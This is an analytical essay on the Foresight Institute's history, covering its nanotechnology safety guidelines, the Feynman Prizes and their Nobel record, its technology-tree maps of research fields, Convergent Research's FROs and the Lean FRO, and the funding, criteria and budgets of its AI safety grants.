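The institute had worried about self-copying machines from the start. *Engines of Creation* warned that such machines might escape and consume the living world, an idea that became known as "grey goo". In February 1999 the institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft rules for the field, and they published a version in 2000. They based the rules partly on those NIH wrote for genetic engineering in the 1970s.

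The central rule of the *Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology* is that nobody should build a machine that can copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The other rules are meant to deprive a runaway replicator of something it would need. Designers could make a machine depend on a fuel or ingredient that does not occur in nature. They could keep the building instructions outside the machine and broadcast them to it, so that it would stop copying when the signal stopped. If a machine had to carry its own instructions, designers could encrypt them so that any copying error would scramble them, which would prevent the machine from evolving. A 2006 revision added scorecards for researchers, companies and governments to rate their own conduct.

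The guidelines are voluntary, and nobody could have broken most of them yet, because nobody has built a machine of this kind. They deal better with accidents than with deliberate misuse, because a government that wanted a replicating weapon would ignore them. Drexler later made the central rule look less necessary. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-moving replicators, and that a fixed factory full of small arms would be both safer and more efficient. This is a case of differential technological development, because it picks the less dangerous of two routes to the same product. But by then, assemblers had dominated the public image of the field for fifteen years.

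### The Feynman Prizes

Drexler traced his ideas to *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman suggested arranging atoms one by one. Historians disagree about the talk's influence, and the anthropologist Toumey (2005) questioned whether it launched nanotechnology. Naming a prize after Feynman nevertheless linked the Foresight Institute, a small advocacy group, to one of the most admired scientists of the twentieth century.

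The institute gave the first Feynman Prize in 1993 and the next in 1995. Since 1997 it has awarded two a year, one for theory and one for experiment, each now worth $5,000. According to the institute's *Feynman Prizes* page, they go to researchers whose recent work has most advanced molecular manufacturing. The institute leaves most of the decision to former winners and other academics.

The entrepreneurs James Von Ehr and Marc Arnold put up most of the $250,000 for the Grand Prize. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, date the prize to November 1995, though the Foresight Institute gives 1996. The arm and the adder have to meet these specifications:

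| Requirement | Robotic arm | 8-bit adder |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum size | A cube 100 nanometres wide | A cube 50 nanometres wide |
| Task | Move to any sequence of positions within a 50-nanometre cube | Add any two 8-bit numbers correctly |
| Standard | Accurate to 0.1 nanometres, with at least 1,000 movements a second for 60 seconds | Show the answer as raised bumps on an atomically precise surface |
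| Copies for the judges | At least 32 | At least 32 |

The two devices are roughly the hand and the brain of an assembler. Freitas and Merkle say the prize was meant to interest scientists and engineers in building the first assembler, though an entry does not have to copy itself or make anything.

Nobody has claimed the Grand Prize in thirty years. New Electronics' *Will the Feynman Grand Prize be won after 20 years?* reported that a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had made progress towards the adder, but the team had not built it. The money was probably never much of an incentive. *Feynman Grand Prize comments* (Hal, 1996), an early internet post about the rules, mentions hopes of raising the prize to $1 million, but it stayed at $250,000, and inflation has since removed about half its value. Drexler said that the commercial rewards for such breakthroughs would far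 exceed the prize. The prize is mainly useful as a public test, because it commits the institute to a definition of success that outsiders can check.

### The claim to have anticipated Nobel laureates

The Foresight Institute's *Press Release Feynman Prizes 2025* (2025) says the annual prizes have "a strong track record of anticipating future Nobel laureates". Besides David Baker, it cites Fraser Stoddart, who won the Feynman Prize in 2007 and shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

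Both examples are correct, but they have to be set against everyone else the institute honoured. By the end of 2025 it had awarded 60 annual prizes to 83 people, counting each person once. The share who later won a Nobel depends a little on how one counts:

| Group | Number | Later Nobel | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honoured, 1993–2025 | 83 people | 2 | 2.4% |
| Everyone honoured by 2007 | 42 people | 2 | 4.8% |
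| Annual prizes awarded | 60 prizes | 2 | 3.3% |

The second row is the fairest to the institute, because Nobels often come decades after the work and recent Feynman laureates have had little time to win one. Eleven of the 42 were members of a single NASA team, which also lowers the share. A third Feynman laureate, Ben Feringa, shared the 2016 Nobel with Stoddart but did not receive the Feynman Prize until 2025.

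The 2026 Nobels did not add to the total, because none of the laureates in chemistry, physics or medicine had received a Feynman Prize. *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2026) names Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai. Francis Halzen won in physics. *Inventors of optogenetics win Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Freeman, 2026) reports that the medicine prize went to Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel.

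For comparison, the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters has awarded the Kavli Prize in Nanoscience since 2008. By 2024 it had gone to 25 people, four of whom (16%) later won a Nobel. Kavli winners tend to be more established, which makes a later Nobel more likely, but the comparison still makes the institute's record look ordinary. The institute also missed the winners of many of the Nobels closest to the Feynman Prize's subject, including those for graphene in 2010 and quantum dots in 2023.

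The institute's choice of Baker is more impressive than its choice of Stoddart. Stoddart made one of the key molecules behind his Nobel Prize in 1991, sixteen years before the institute honoured him. By then he held a named chair at UCLA and had directed the California NanoSystems Institute (Foresight Nanotech Institute, 2007), so he was already well established. Baker's group published Top7, a protein with a shape not found in nature, in November 2003, and the institute gave him and his colleague Brian Kuhlman its theory prize the following year. Drexler had proposed designed proteins as a route to molecular machines in 1981, so the institute was well placed to see why Baker's work mattered.

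Other early choices also look good in hindsight. Nadrian Seeman, who built rigid structures out of DNA, won the Feynman Prize in 1995 and the Kavli Prize in 2010. Chad Mirkin won the same two prizes in 2002 and 2024. Seeman told Shinn and Marcovich that he had been alone in his field when he began, and by 2008 about two dozen university laboratories were doing similar work.

### Did the winners work on molecular manufacturing?

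A prize for advancing molecular manufacturing could achieve its aim even if no winner received a Nobel. By a rough count, about six of the 60 prizes went to work on machines like Drexler's or the reactions they would need, all of it theory or computer modelling. The last of these went to Robert Freitas of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in 2009. About ten more were for imaging or moving single atoms and molecules with fine probes, which is relevant to placing atoms but is not manufacturing. Most of the others went to research on DNA structures, nanotubes, molecular electronics, new materials and simulation methods. In 2024 the theory prize went to Klaus-Robert Müller for applying machine learning to science.

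Shinn and Marcovich counted 46 laureates from 1993 to 2007, gathered information on 22 lead scientists and interviewed 12, along with Peterson. Most of the laureates they interviewed had never been associated with the institute or with Drexler's vision, and many knew little about it or seemed uninterested. Very few shared his priorities. Drexler wanted machines that would solve practical problems, while the laureates were mostly looking for new scientific questions. UPI reported that Don Brenner, accepting the 2002 theory prize for modelling molecular machines, told the audience that the research was "kind of like a hobby, like stamp collecting".

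Twelve interviews are a small sample, and a scientist can advance a technology without believing in it. Seeman's DNA structures may prove useful to molecular manufacturing whatever he thought of Drexler. But the institute could not easily have given two prizes a year only to believers, because too few scientists were working on assemblers. If it had kept strictly to the prize's stated purpose, it would soon have run out of candidates. Judging by the list of winners, the selectors mostly honoured good nanoscience instead, which gave the prize prestige.

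### Atomically precise construction in 2025 and 2026

The most precise construction today uses the scanning tunnelling microscope, the tool that Drexler's group pointed to in 2001. Michelle Simmons, who won the experimental prize in 2015, uses it to place phosphorus atoms in silicon. In December 2025 her company, Silicon Quantum Computing, reported an 11-qubit quantum processor made this way. This work shows that people can build a useful device by placing selected atoms in chosen positions. But the microscope is vastly larger than what it builds and works on small areas of a surface, which makes it a poor model for cheap manufacturing in bulk.

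Protein design has produced more practical results. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine based on a designed protein particle, and in February 2025 Baker's group reported enzymes, designed from scratch by computer, that carry out a multi-step reaction. These products are atomically precise, and living cells make them in large quantities. They are much closer to the protein route Drexler described in 1981 than to the diamond-like machinery of *Nanosystems*. So far, they also fit Smalley's view that such precise chemistry would stay close to biology.

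Nobody has built a nanoscale arm that meets the Grand Prize rules, let alone an assembler. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help to fight poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease. Designed proteins have begun to help a little against disease, but the machines the Foresight Institute was set up to promote still exist only as calculations and simulations.

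## Mapping a field before funding it

Funders of distant technologies often cannot tell which line of research is most likely to succeed, as the National Research Council found with molecular manufacturing. To help with this, the Foresight Institute has drawn technology trees, which map the capabilities and open problems on the way to a distant technical goal. The idea comes from strategy games, where players need simple technologies before they can invent complex ones.

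To build a tree, someone picks a goal and works out the capabilities needed to reach it. Under each capability, they list the problems still in the way, ideas for solving them, and the laboratories, companies and non-profits already at work. A funder can then look for a problem that holds up a lot of other research and that few people are trying to solve. This applies the tests of importance and neglectedness to single problems instead of whole fields.

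### One branch of the secure AI tree

The Foresight Institute (2025) announced the Secure Multipolar AI Tech Tree in its June newsletter. "Multipolar" means that many people and organisations have powerful AI systems instead of just one. *Tech tree for secure multipolar AI*, a post introducing the tree, gives five goals: a cooperative AI ecosystem, privacy-preserving collaboration, secure and robust AI, transparent and verifiable AI, and aligned AI agents. The AI researcher Linda Petrini built the tree, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the final version. Black nodes stand for capabilities, orange ones for challenges and green ones for possible solutions.

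Privacy-preserving collaboration is the easiest goal to follow down the tree. Hospitals could train better diagnostic models if they pooled their records, but privacy rules often prevent this. Secure multi-party computation would help, because it lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Suppose three hospitals want to know their total number of patients with a rare disease, but none will reveal its own number. Each hospital splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two.

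| Hospital | Patients | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 71 | −90 | 39 |
| B | 35 | 12 | 48 | −25 |
| C | 50 | −33 | 60 | 23 |
| Total | 105 | 50 | 18 | 37 |

Each hospital then adds up the three pieces it holds and announces the result. The announced numbers, 50, 18 and 37, add up to the correct total of 105, although no hospital has seen another's count.

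The answer can reveal the inputs even when the inputs themselves are kept secret. If only two hospitals took part, each could subtract its own count from the total and find the other's. Adding a little random noise to the answer would help, but would make it less accurate. The method is also slow, especially for training a large AI model, because the parties have to keep exchanging messages. A funder could therefore pay for faster protocols, or for better ways to limit what an answer reveals.

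The tree also shows who is already working in the area. It lists OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for this kind of computation. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to work with OpenMined on testing AI systems when the data or models must stay confidential. A funder looking for neglected problems might conclude that capable people are already working on this branch and look elsewhere. Another challenge on the tree is that AI systems learning alongside one another can become selfish, or keep changing their behaviour, instead of settling into stable cooperation. A funder could use that description almost word for word in a call for proposals.

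In *It's Time to Harvest the Secure AI Tech Tree*, Andrew Trask, who leads OpenMined, called the tree one of the clearest and most complete lists of the ingredients of secure AI. But he pointed out that nearly every solution on it combines techniques from different branches (for example, adding noise to a multi-party computation), and that the tree does not show what the finished combination would look like. He also asked what would give anyone an incentive to build it. A tree is poorly suited to answering either question because it separates techniques that engineers will have to combine.

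### The five earlier trees

The institute had already drawn trees for longevity, nanotechnology, neurotechnology, space and cryptography, which it also called "intelligent cooperation". Allison Duettmann, the institute's chief executive, thought reports could be tedious to read and described a tree as a "graphical wikipedia" that shows how ideas are related. The contributors included the chief technologist of the satellite company Planet Labs and the heads of Convergent Research and E11 Bio, a non-profit that maps brains.

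The longevity tree shows how ambitious these maps were. *Longevity Tech Tree Prototype v.3* (King, 2021) fits more than a hundred boxes onto one page, ranging from eating less and stem cell therapy to head transplants, mind uploading and "slowing time". A second page expands one topic, the microbes that live in and on the body, and lists diagnostic methods, treatments, related diseases, laboratories and companies. A funder would need this much detail on every topic, but the prototype provides it only for this one.

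The other trees also mixed problems that a laboratory could start on now with problems for a later century. The Foresight Institute suggests several routes through them. In nanotechnology, one leads to materials that could replace silicon in computer chips, and another to better control over how nanoparticles assemble. The cryptography tree covers private smart contracts, which are agreements that run as software on a blockchain. The neurotechnology tree began with brain–computer interfaces. The space tree includes finding out what asteroids are made of, but also warming or cooling a planet with giant mirrors. A small grant could pay for a better way to measure how cells recycle their parts, which is on the longevity tree, but it would do very little to advance work on giant mirrors.

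### The plan to fund research by vote

The institute wanted people to fund projects through the trees as well as read them, and it presented the plan at ETHDenver, a cryptocurrency conference, in early 2022. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members control a shared fund by voting and record their decisions on a blockchain, would hold the money. Foresight Institute's *Tech trees to crowd source and crowd fund science* describes a process in which researchers would post challenges at their node of the tree and entrepreneurs would bid with projects. Experts and funders would then choose among the bids in a vote weighted by reputation. For example, one specialist with a weight of five would outvote two newcomers with a weight of two each.

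The institute had not decided how members would earn reputation, and it asked the audience for ideas. If reputation had come mainly from expertise in the field, the vote would have given most weight to close specialists, who were the harshest reviewers in the Harvard experiment. The Wolfram Institute's *How Democratic Coarse-Graining Filters Against Some of the Research That Matters Most* makes the broader argument against science DAOs that voting itself screens out some important work.

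There is no public record of the DAO awarding money. A Foresight Institute sign-up form listed it among projects "currently under construction". The institute did run a simpler scheme on Gitcoin, a website for paying people in cryptocurrency. According to Foresight Institute's *Bounty time*, experts posted challenges from the five trees, researchers sent in answers and project proposals, and the institute paid bounties for them. It also offered to discuss collaborating with anyone who gave a good answer. This scheme kept the public challenges but left the decisions with the institute, much like an ordinary prize competition. Duettmann had noted that a bounty system based on cryptocurrency would have few users, which may be one reason the larger plan went no further.

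### Convergent Research and its Gap Map

Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, an American non-profit, in 2021 to find missing scientific tools and set up teams to build them. Marblestone led it until 1 December 2026. Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions, including the Foresight Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

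In April 2025, Convergent Research published the *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, which lists gaps that hold back research, the tools or datasets that could fill them, and the groups and papers relevant to each. It covers 20 fields and draws on hundreds of conversations with scientists and others. One entry proposes a shared record of how materials are made, including failed experiments. The map also includes a fusion-powered spaceplane and AI systems that answer scientific questions but have no long-term goals of their own.

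The Foresight Institute's trees start from a distant goal and work backwards, while Convergent looks for something missing today that would help with many goals. Marblestone (2025), in *A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping*, compares research problems to dominoes and advises funders to ask how many other problems solving one would help solve, rather than how interesting it is. Convergent says its Gap Map is not a ranked list, so donors still have to answer that question themselves when choosing among its entries.

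Convergent fills some of the gaps itself by founding focused research organisations (FROs). *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025) describes a typical FRO as one that has 10 to 30 full-time staff, costs $20–50 million and lasts three to seven years. At the end, its work can move to a permanent non-profit, a government body or a company. An FRO differs from a five-year NIH grant mainly because the money pays for a whole team of scientists, engineers and managers who build one thing together. It does not necessarily last longer.

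The cheapest typical FRO costs two and a half times what the Foresight Institute received in contributions in 2024, so the institute's own grants could pay for a small experiment at a node but not for a major piece of equipment. Even Convergent cannot fund work on every gap on its map. Marblestone and Gamick estimate that 100 to 200 of the gaps would suit an FRO. At the usual price of an FRO, funding them all would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion.

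Convergent had launched ten FROs by December 2025. In an interview for the Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* (2025), Marblestone listed their early results, including a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of measuring proteins and the largest map so far of which drugs act on which targets in the body. A few FROs had become new non-profits, but the first major companies from them were still to come. Sam Rodriques, who proposed the FRO model with Marblestone in 2020, called it "still an experiment".

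### The Lean FRO

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so precisely that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. Anyone who trusts the kernel and understands what the theorem states can accept the proof without trusting its author. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and volunteers built Mathlib, a large library of checked mathematics that new proofs can draw on.

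Mathematicians needed software like Lean, but they build careers on theorems, not on maintaining code. Marblestone and Gamick had a hunch that better tools for mathematics would help many other sciences, and they picked out Lean early in their road-mapping. De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich launched the Lean FRO in July 2023 with money from the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the philanthropist Richard Merkin. The FRO has five years to make Lean faster, easier to use and able to support itself. In July 2025 the financier Alex Gerko gave the FRO another $5 million and Mathlib the same amount, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*.

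The Mathlib Initiative reported that by late 2025 Mathlib had more than 1.9 million lines of mathematics from over 500 contributors. The Lean FRO cannot take credit for most of that, because the library was already large when the FRO started. Its own, less visible work has been to extend Lean's standard library and build tools that automatically fill in routine proof steps. Its plan for September 2026 to February 2027 also describes three AI projects. In Tau Ceti, mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs and AI reviewers check them against public standards. Hex uses AI agents to write algebra software along with proofs that it is correct, and Palomar is a public register of results that Lean has verified.

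AI systems now use Lean heavily, and Marblestone credits the FRO's software with helping to create an industry of AI companies for mathematics, some now worth over $1 billion. He and Gamick chose the right tool, but partly for a different reason. They first valued Lean because it would help mathematicians trust one another's proofs, and its importance to AI came later.

The FRO still has work to do on trust. After publishing a postmortem on one fault, it is adding safeguards to the kernel and supporting independently written kernels, so that users can check a proof with more than one kernel. It must also find permanent funding by the middle of 2028, when its five-year term ends. It is too early to say whether the exit, the last part of the FRO model, will work in this case.

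### Objections to maps

A map of a field depends on who draws it. Duettmann said that building a tree involves deciding how much detail to include and what to emphasise, and the secure AI tree had one lead curator. Its title reflects the contested assumption that a world with many powerful AI systems can be made safe. A reader of the announcement asked what would stop somebody from building a dangerous AI outside the cooperative system. Another reader asked the tree's chatbot the same question, and it replied that no existing scheme could reliably prevent this. A donor who shares that worry would want a different tree, perhaps one about controlling access to computer chips.

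When a map of a field lists no one working on a problem, the problem may be neglected or unworkable, or the curator may not know who is working on it.

Marblestone accepts that roadmaps are "opinionated". He thinks a good one should combine views that no single participant fully shares, and he advises inviting newcomers as well as experts. Publishing a map does not remove the curator's bias, but it lets outsiders see the curator's opinions and object to specific ones. This is a clear advantage over an NIH study section, whose reviewers also have opinions about their field that outsiders cannot look up.

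Maps of a field go out of date quickly. King's longevity map of 2021 listed the microbiome testing company uBiome, which had gone bankrupt in 2019. The Lean FRO, which is responsible for only one piece of software, now plans six months ahead instead of a year because its field is "changing too quickly". A map of all of secure AI must go out of date at least as fast. Yet the Coordination Network's *Foresight Tech Trees cn.v2*, a page from the group whose software runs the secure AI tree, marks the project as "completed". Convergent sensibly invites corrections to the Gap Map, but this works only if someone keeps paying staff to check them.

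Convergent made a similar adjustment in managing its FROs. It first set fixed numerical targets years in advance, as DARPA does, and found that teams could not predict the right ones. It now asks for a clear final aim and lets teams revise their nearer goals several times a year.

The most serious objection is that maps favour problems that people can name in advance. Marblestone concedes much of this, writing that a roadmap to human-level play at Go or Atari games would have been hard to draw beforehand because nobody knew what a solution would require. The same is true of AI safety. Researchers can state exactly what a secure multi-party computation must hide, but they still disagree about what it would mean for a very capable AI to be aligned. A funder who relied on a map would tend to spend more on privacy and security, where the problems are well defined, even if the less defined problems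 mattered more. Marblestone and Gamick reply that most research does not need an FRO and that other kinds of funding should support open-ended work. This is a good answer for Convergent, which wants to build tools, but it is less help to a donor who is using a map to divide a whole budget.

### Have maps changed funding decisions?

The Lean FRO is the best evidence that mapping a field can identify projects to fund. Marblestone and Gamick identified Lean through road-mapping before donors paid for the organisation, although they are describing their own success and admit they started from a hunch. The Gap Map played no part, because it came out almost two years after the FRO began.

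Marblestone also cites a 2018 paper by Harrison Specht and Nikolai Slavov on how to measure the proteins in single cells far more sensitively and quickly. He says it led to the founding of the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, the FRO behind the 27-fold improvement. Specht and Slavov helped to found the institute, so their roadmap also served as a proposal. It was probably persuasive because they were ready to do the work.

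There is much less evidence that the Foresight Institute's trees have guided its grants. The newsletter that announced the secure AI tree also reminded readers of a deadline for AI safety grants, in areas that included security and interactions among many AI systems. These areas overlap with the tree, but the call was already open, so the institute cannot have chosen them from the finished tree, though earlier drafts may have influenced the choice. Nobody at the institute appears to have named a grant that it made or refused because of a tree.

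Britain's ARIA has gone further in tying money to defined areas. With Convergent, it invited ideas for FROs in fields it had already defined, such as mathematics for safe AI and devices that connect to the brain. Nearly 100 teams applied, and five won places on a six-month programme to develop their plans, with funding expected for one or two. ARIA's choice of fields clearly shaped the proposals, but this does not show that the resulting projects were better than those an open call would have found.

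A good map may also fail to attract enough money, or set a goal that nobody can yet reach. Marblestone recommends several roadmaps, including one that Drexler and colleagues published in 2007 for molecular manufacturing, a technology that is still theoretical.

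## The Foresight Institute's AI grants, 2023 to 2026

The Foresight Institute launched its AI safety grants in August 2023, almost two years before it published its technology tree for secure AI. The grant programme began with a recurring gift of about $1 million a year and covered three subjects that the institute called "potentially under-explored". These were neurotechnology, including brain emulation, as a way to create software with human values; computer security and cryptography for AI systems; and ways for many AI systems and people to interact safely, without some of them colluding against the rest.

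The staff already knew these subjects well. Allison Duettmann, who then ran the institute, had hosted yearly workshops on AI strategy since 2017, and from 2020 the workshops dealt more with security and cryptography. The choice of subjects therefore reflected the institute's contacts as well as gaps left by other funders.

The programme soon ran short of money. When the Foresight Institute asked for more on Manifund, a website where donors back charitable projects, it had given $440,000 to ten projects. It estimated that those ten could have used $2.4 million well, and it had turned away twelve other applications that it thought deserved support. This shows that researchers wanted the grants, but it is weaker evidence that the subjects were neglected, because researchers will apply wherever somebody offers money. The institute admitted that it might have picked the wrong subjects, in which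 case even successful projects would do little for AI safety.

### From three subjects to the AI Nodes

In November 2024 the Foresight Institute added a fourth area, automating research and forecasting. In 2025 it published narrower requests within each of the four. In the security request, *Request for Proposals*, it asked for AI tools that find software flaws, mathematical proofs that systems behave as designed, and computing hubs owned by communities or individuals. Researchers could still propose something else within the four areas, but the staff advised against it in the May 2025 guidelines, *AI Safety Grant Program*.

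A few months later, the institute announced on its *Secure AI Grant* page that it was changing the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in that round. It explained the change in November, in its newsletter *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*. The Nodes are shared workspaces that offer grants, desks, events and computers. From then on, the institute favoured "AI-first" projects, which use AI as their main tool, and applicants who would work at a Node. In exceptional cases, it would also consider people who wanted only money.

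By spring 2026 the Berlin Node was hosting many events. Royes's *A Node Manager's Diary April and May* describes a meeting of people who build decentralised versions of the web, a 12-hour workshop on AI research agents and a class on digital privacy. The private computers took longer to arrive, and at an early open evening in Berlin the Foresight Institute told visitors that the computers were coming soon.

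After early September 2026, the institute added a partner Node in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. It wants a worldwide network of independent hubs, but it still gives priority to people who can spend time in San Francisco or Berlin, which already have many AI researchers.

The programme's size and scope have changed about once a year:

| Date | Scope | Announced yearly budget | Usual grant |
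|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Three areas | $1–1.2 million | First ten averaged $44,000 |
| November 2024 | Four areas | $1.5–2 million | Not stated |
| January 2025 | Four areas | $4.5–5.5 million | $10,000 to over $300,000 |
| Spring 2026 | Seven areas, tied to the Nodes | About $3 million | $10,000–100,000 |
| October 2026 | Seven areas in three parts | Not stated | $30,000–100,000 |

### The call that closed in October 2026

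The first part of the latest call is about local compute, meaning computers that people own and control instead of renting time on a large company's machines. The Foresight Institute's *I. Local Compute* asks for a small cluster that an ordinary person could set up at home, with software that needs no expert knowledge. The institute would also like a business plan. For example, the owner might cover the cost by selling spare computing time.

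The second part, *II. Coordination and accountability*, includes cooperation among people and AI systems, which the Foresight Institute has funded since 2023. It also covers when people should keep control of a decision. The institute thinks they should if human control improves the result, if it matters for its own sake (for instance, because somebody has to be responsible), or if giving it up would be irreversible. Otherwise, it argues, human oversight can waste the benefits of AI or create the appearance of control when nobody is in charge. The institute wants evidence and tools that distinguish these cases.

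In the same part, the institute asks for work on AI insurance. An insurer that could judge the danger of an AI company's practices would charge careful companies less, which would give every company a reason to be careful. But the worst accidents would cost far more than any insurer could pay. For example, if an accident that does $1 trillion of damage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. An insurer that can pay at most $1 billion would expect to pay only $1 million a year, so a fair premium would reflect a thousandth of the expected damage. The institute suggests several ways around this, such as making companies liable for near misses or having AI developers insure one another.

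The third part returns to the Foresight Institute's older interests: nanotechnology, brain emulation, and ways to replace ageing tissue or preserve organs and whole people until medicine improves. The institute wants AI to do much of the work, such as designing and simulating molecular machines.

The spring call had a separate heading for computer security and listed forecasting tools under AI for science. The call no longer includes either, though some security projects would still fit its second part, which covers monitoring AI agents and verifying what they do. The institute says it chose areas that are "largely neglected" and that it is "uniquely suited" to fund, but it does not explain why security and forecasting no longer qualify.

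### From application to payment

The Foresight Institute's staff check each application, and technical advisers then review the stronger ones. In its January 2025 rules, the institute promised at least three advisers for each of these proposals and a 15-minute interview with the applicant. By May the rules no longer specified the number of advisers, and the interview was optional. Applicants in the 2026 round may get written questions or a short call. The institute expects to take about three months, so it should announce its decisions around the end of January 2027. It does not give unsuccessful applicants individual feedback.

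A successful applicant then has to pass due diligence. The institute asks about criminal proceedings, bankruptcy and any connections to its own people, and it wants an itemised budget and a project plan. It usually pays the whole grant at once. For larger projects that last several years, it may pay in stages, releasing each payment only after the grantee meets the previous milestones. Grantees had to submit a progress report every six months under the 2025 rules, and are asked for brief updates "at regular intervals" under the 2026 call.

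The institute caps overheads, such as rent and administration, at 10% of the direct cost of the research, so a $100,000 grant can include about $9,100 of overhead. The cap suits independent researchers and small teams better than universities, which often charge several times that rate. In its Manifund appeal, the institute itself planned to keep 20% of any new money for running the programme. That share would also cover advisers, checks on grantees and evaluation of the results.

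The 2026 criteria are fit with the call, effect on existential risk from AI, feasibility if AGI arrives soon, use of AI, ability to carry out the work, and a high potential reward that justifies a high risk. Grantees must also make their code, data and results open source. In the spring, the institute only preferred open source and accepted "specific reasons" for an exception.

These criteria partly conflict. The institute encourages speculative projects but gives priority to strong teams with proven expertise. A similar preference may help explain why the European Research Council's panels were hardest on novel applicants who were early in their careers. The existential risk criterion fits the third part of the call especially badly. In the spring, the Foresight Institute said that its AI safety criteria did not apply to longevity or nanotechnology. It dropped that exemption from the October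 call, so a proposal to preserve donated organs now formally has to show that it would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

The 2025 rules excluded general alignment research, but the programme's past grantees include the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MATS Research, all already well known to other AI safety donors. Their grants may have been for unusual projects within the institute's chosen areas.

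### Lightcone Commons

Applicants to the 2026 call can let the institute pass their proposals to Lightcone Commons, an online platform through which donors divide money among projects. The platform's team had already helped build the software for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, a post by one of the platform's evaluators, confirms that the platform uses the same basic method as the fund, the S-Process.

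According to the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, each funder states which projects to support and how much each project should receive before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Funders who do not want to read applications can follow the choices of evaluators they trust. When several funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

Suppose one funder has $3 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while a second has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, with the first funder paying $75,000 and the second paying $25,000. The second funder then adds the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 in total. The platform charges a 3% fee on top, and an evaluator who recommended the grant gets another 2%.

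No funder can block another's grant, so a project needs only one enthusiastic backer with enough money. The same is true under the champion rules that some funders use instead of average scores. The organisers expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, with recommendations due on 22 October 2026. The Foresight Institute's call closed nine days later, so its applicants can enter only later rounds.

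Sharing applications saves researchers work and gives a good proposal a second chance. It also complicates the institute's claim to fund what others overlook. The largest donors in the first round include Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, both of whom already give heavily to AI safety. A grant from the institute adds little if they would fund the project anyway, but the institute may add a lot by finding researchers they would never have met.

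### Announced budgets and audited spending

In 2024 the Foresight Institute spent $1.52 million on its AI Safety Program, about 41% of its total expenses of $3.75 million. That amount was more than the $1–1.2 million it had announced in 2023, and just within the range it announced in November 2024. Some of the money may have covered costs other than grants, though the accounts list salaries separately.

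The institute budgeted $4.5–5.5 million for AI grants in 2025, more than it spent on all its activities in 2024. It had ended 2024 with $1.42 million in restricted gifts for AI safety, less than a third of the new minimum, so it needed either new donations or money from its general funds. In autumn 2025 it cut back a funding round, and by spring 2026 its budget was about $3 million, which also had to cover longevity and nanotechnology. The institute attributed the cut to its change of focus and did not mention a shortage of money. Even so, applicants should treat its announced budgets as plans that may change.

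Restricted gifts largely decide which of the institute's interests grow. At the end of 2024, the restricted funds were for four purposes:

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation endowment | $2,027,648 | 48% |
| AI safety | $1,424,369 | 34% |
| Feynman Prizes | $421,984 | 10% |
| Fellowship | $340,865 | 8% |

A year earlier, these funds had totalled $412,722. Most of the growth came from cryptocurrency that donors gave for AI safety and an endowment. They gave only $17,183 in cryptocurrency without conditions. During the year, the institute met the conditions on $3.31 million of restricted money, equal to 88% of its total spending. Longevity and space research, which it also promotes, had no restricted funds of their own.

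The institute's AI workshops began years before the large gifts, so the donors did not create its interest in AI. But they strongly influenced how much it could do in each field. On Manifund, the institute offered to let funders give to just one of its three AI areas. It also had $4.67 million in unrestricted net assets at the end of 2024, although it counted only about $1.6 million as available for general spending within a year.

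Gifts of cryptocurrency also carry a financial risk, because a fall in the price of bitcoin could reduce what the institute has to spend. Its general rule is to convert most of these gifts into dollars as soon as it reasonably can, and its board must approve any decision to keep them longer. At the end of 2024 it still held coins, mostly bitcoin, that it valued at $3.04 million, the price when it acquired them. They made up about a third of its recorded assets.

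The backers of the Nodes include Protocol Labs, which develops decentralised data storage, and the investment firms Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital. Protocol Labs has an obvious interest in decentralised computing, but this does not show that it chose the programme's theme.

### Short deadlines for distant goals

The institute favours projects that can produce concrete results within one to three years because it thinks AGI may arrive soon. If it is right, research that takes ten years could come too late to affect whether AGI is safe, and by then AI systems might be able to do the same research faster and more cheaply.

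A simple calculation shows how much depends on the forecast. Suppose a two-year project would produce one unit of benefit, and a ten-year project would produce B units, but only if AGI has not arrived first. If q is the chance that AGI arrives within ten years, the longer project is the better choice when

B × (1 − q) > 1

The longer project's benefit must be more than twice as large if q is 50%, and more than five times as large if q is 80%. Someone who expects AGI soon can therefore prefer short projects without being short-sighted. But a preference for results within three years puts very large long-term benefits at a disadvantage, and the calculation assumes that the longer project becomes worthless once AGI exists. That assumption may be wrong for brain preservation, for example, which would help patients at any time.

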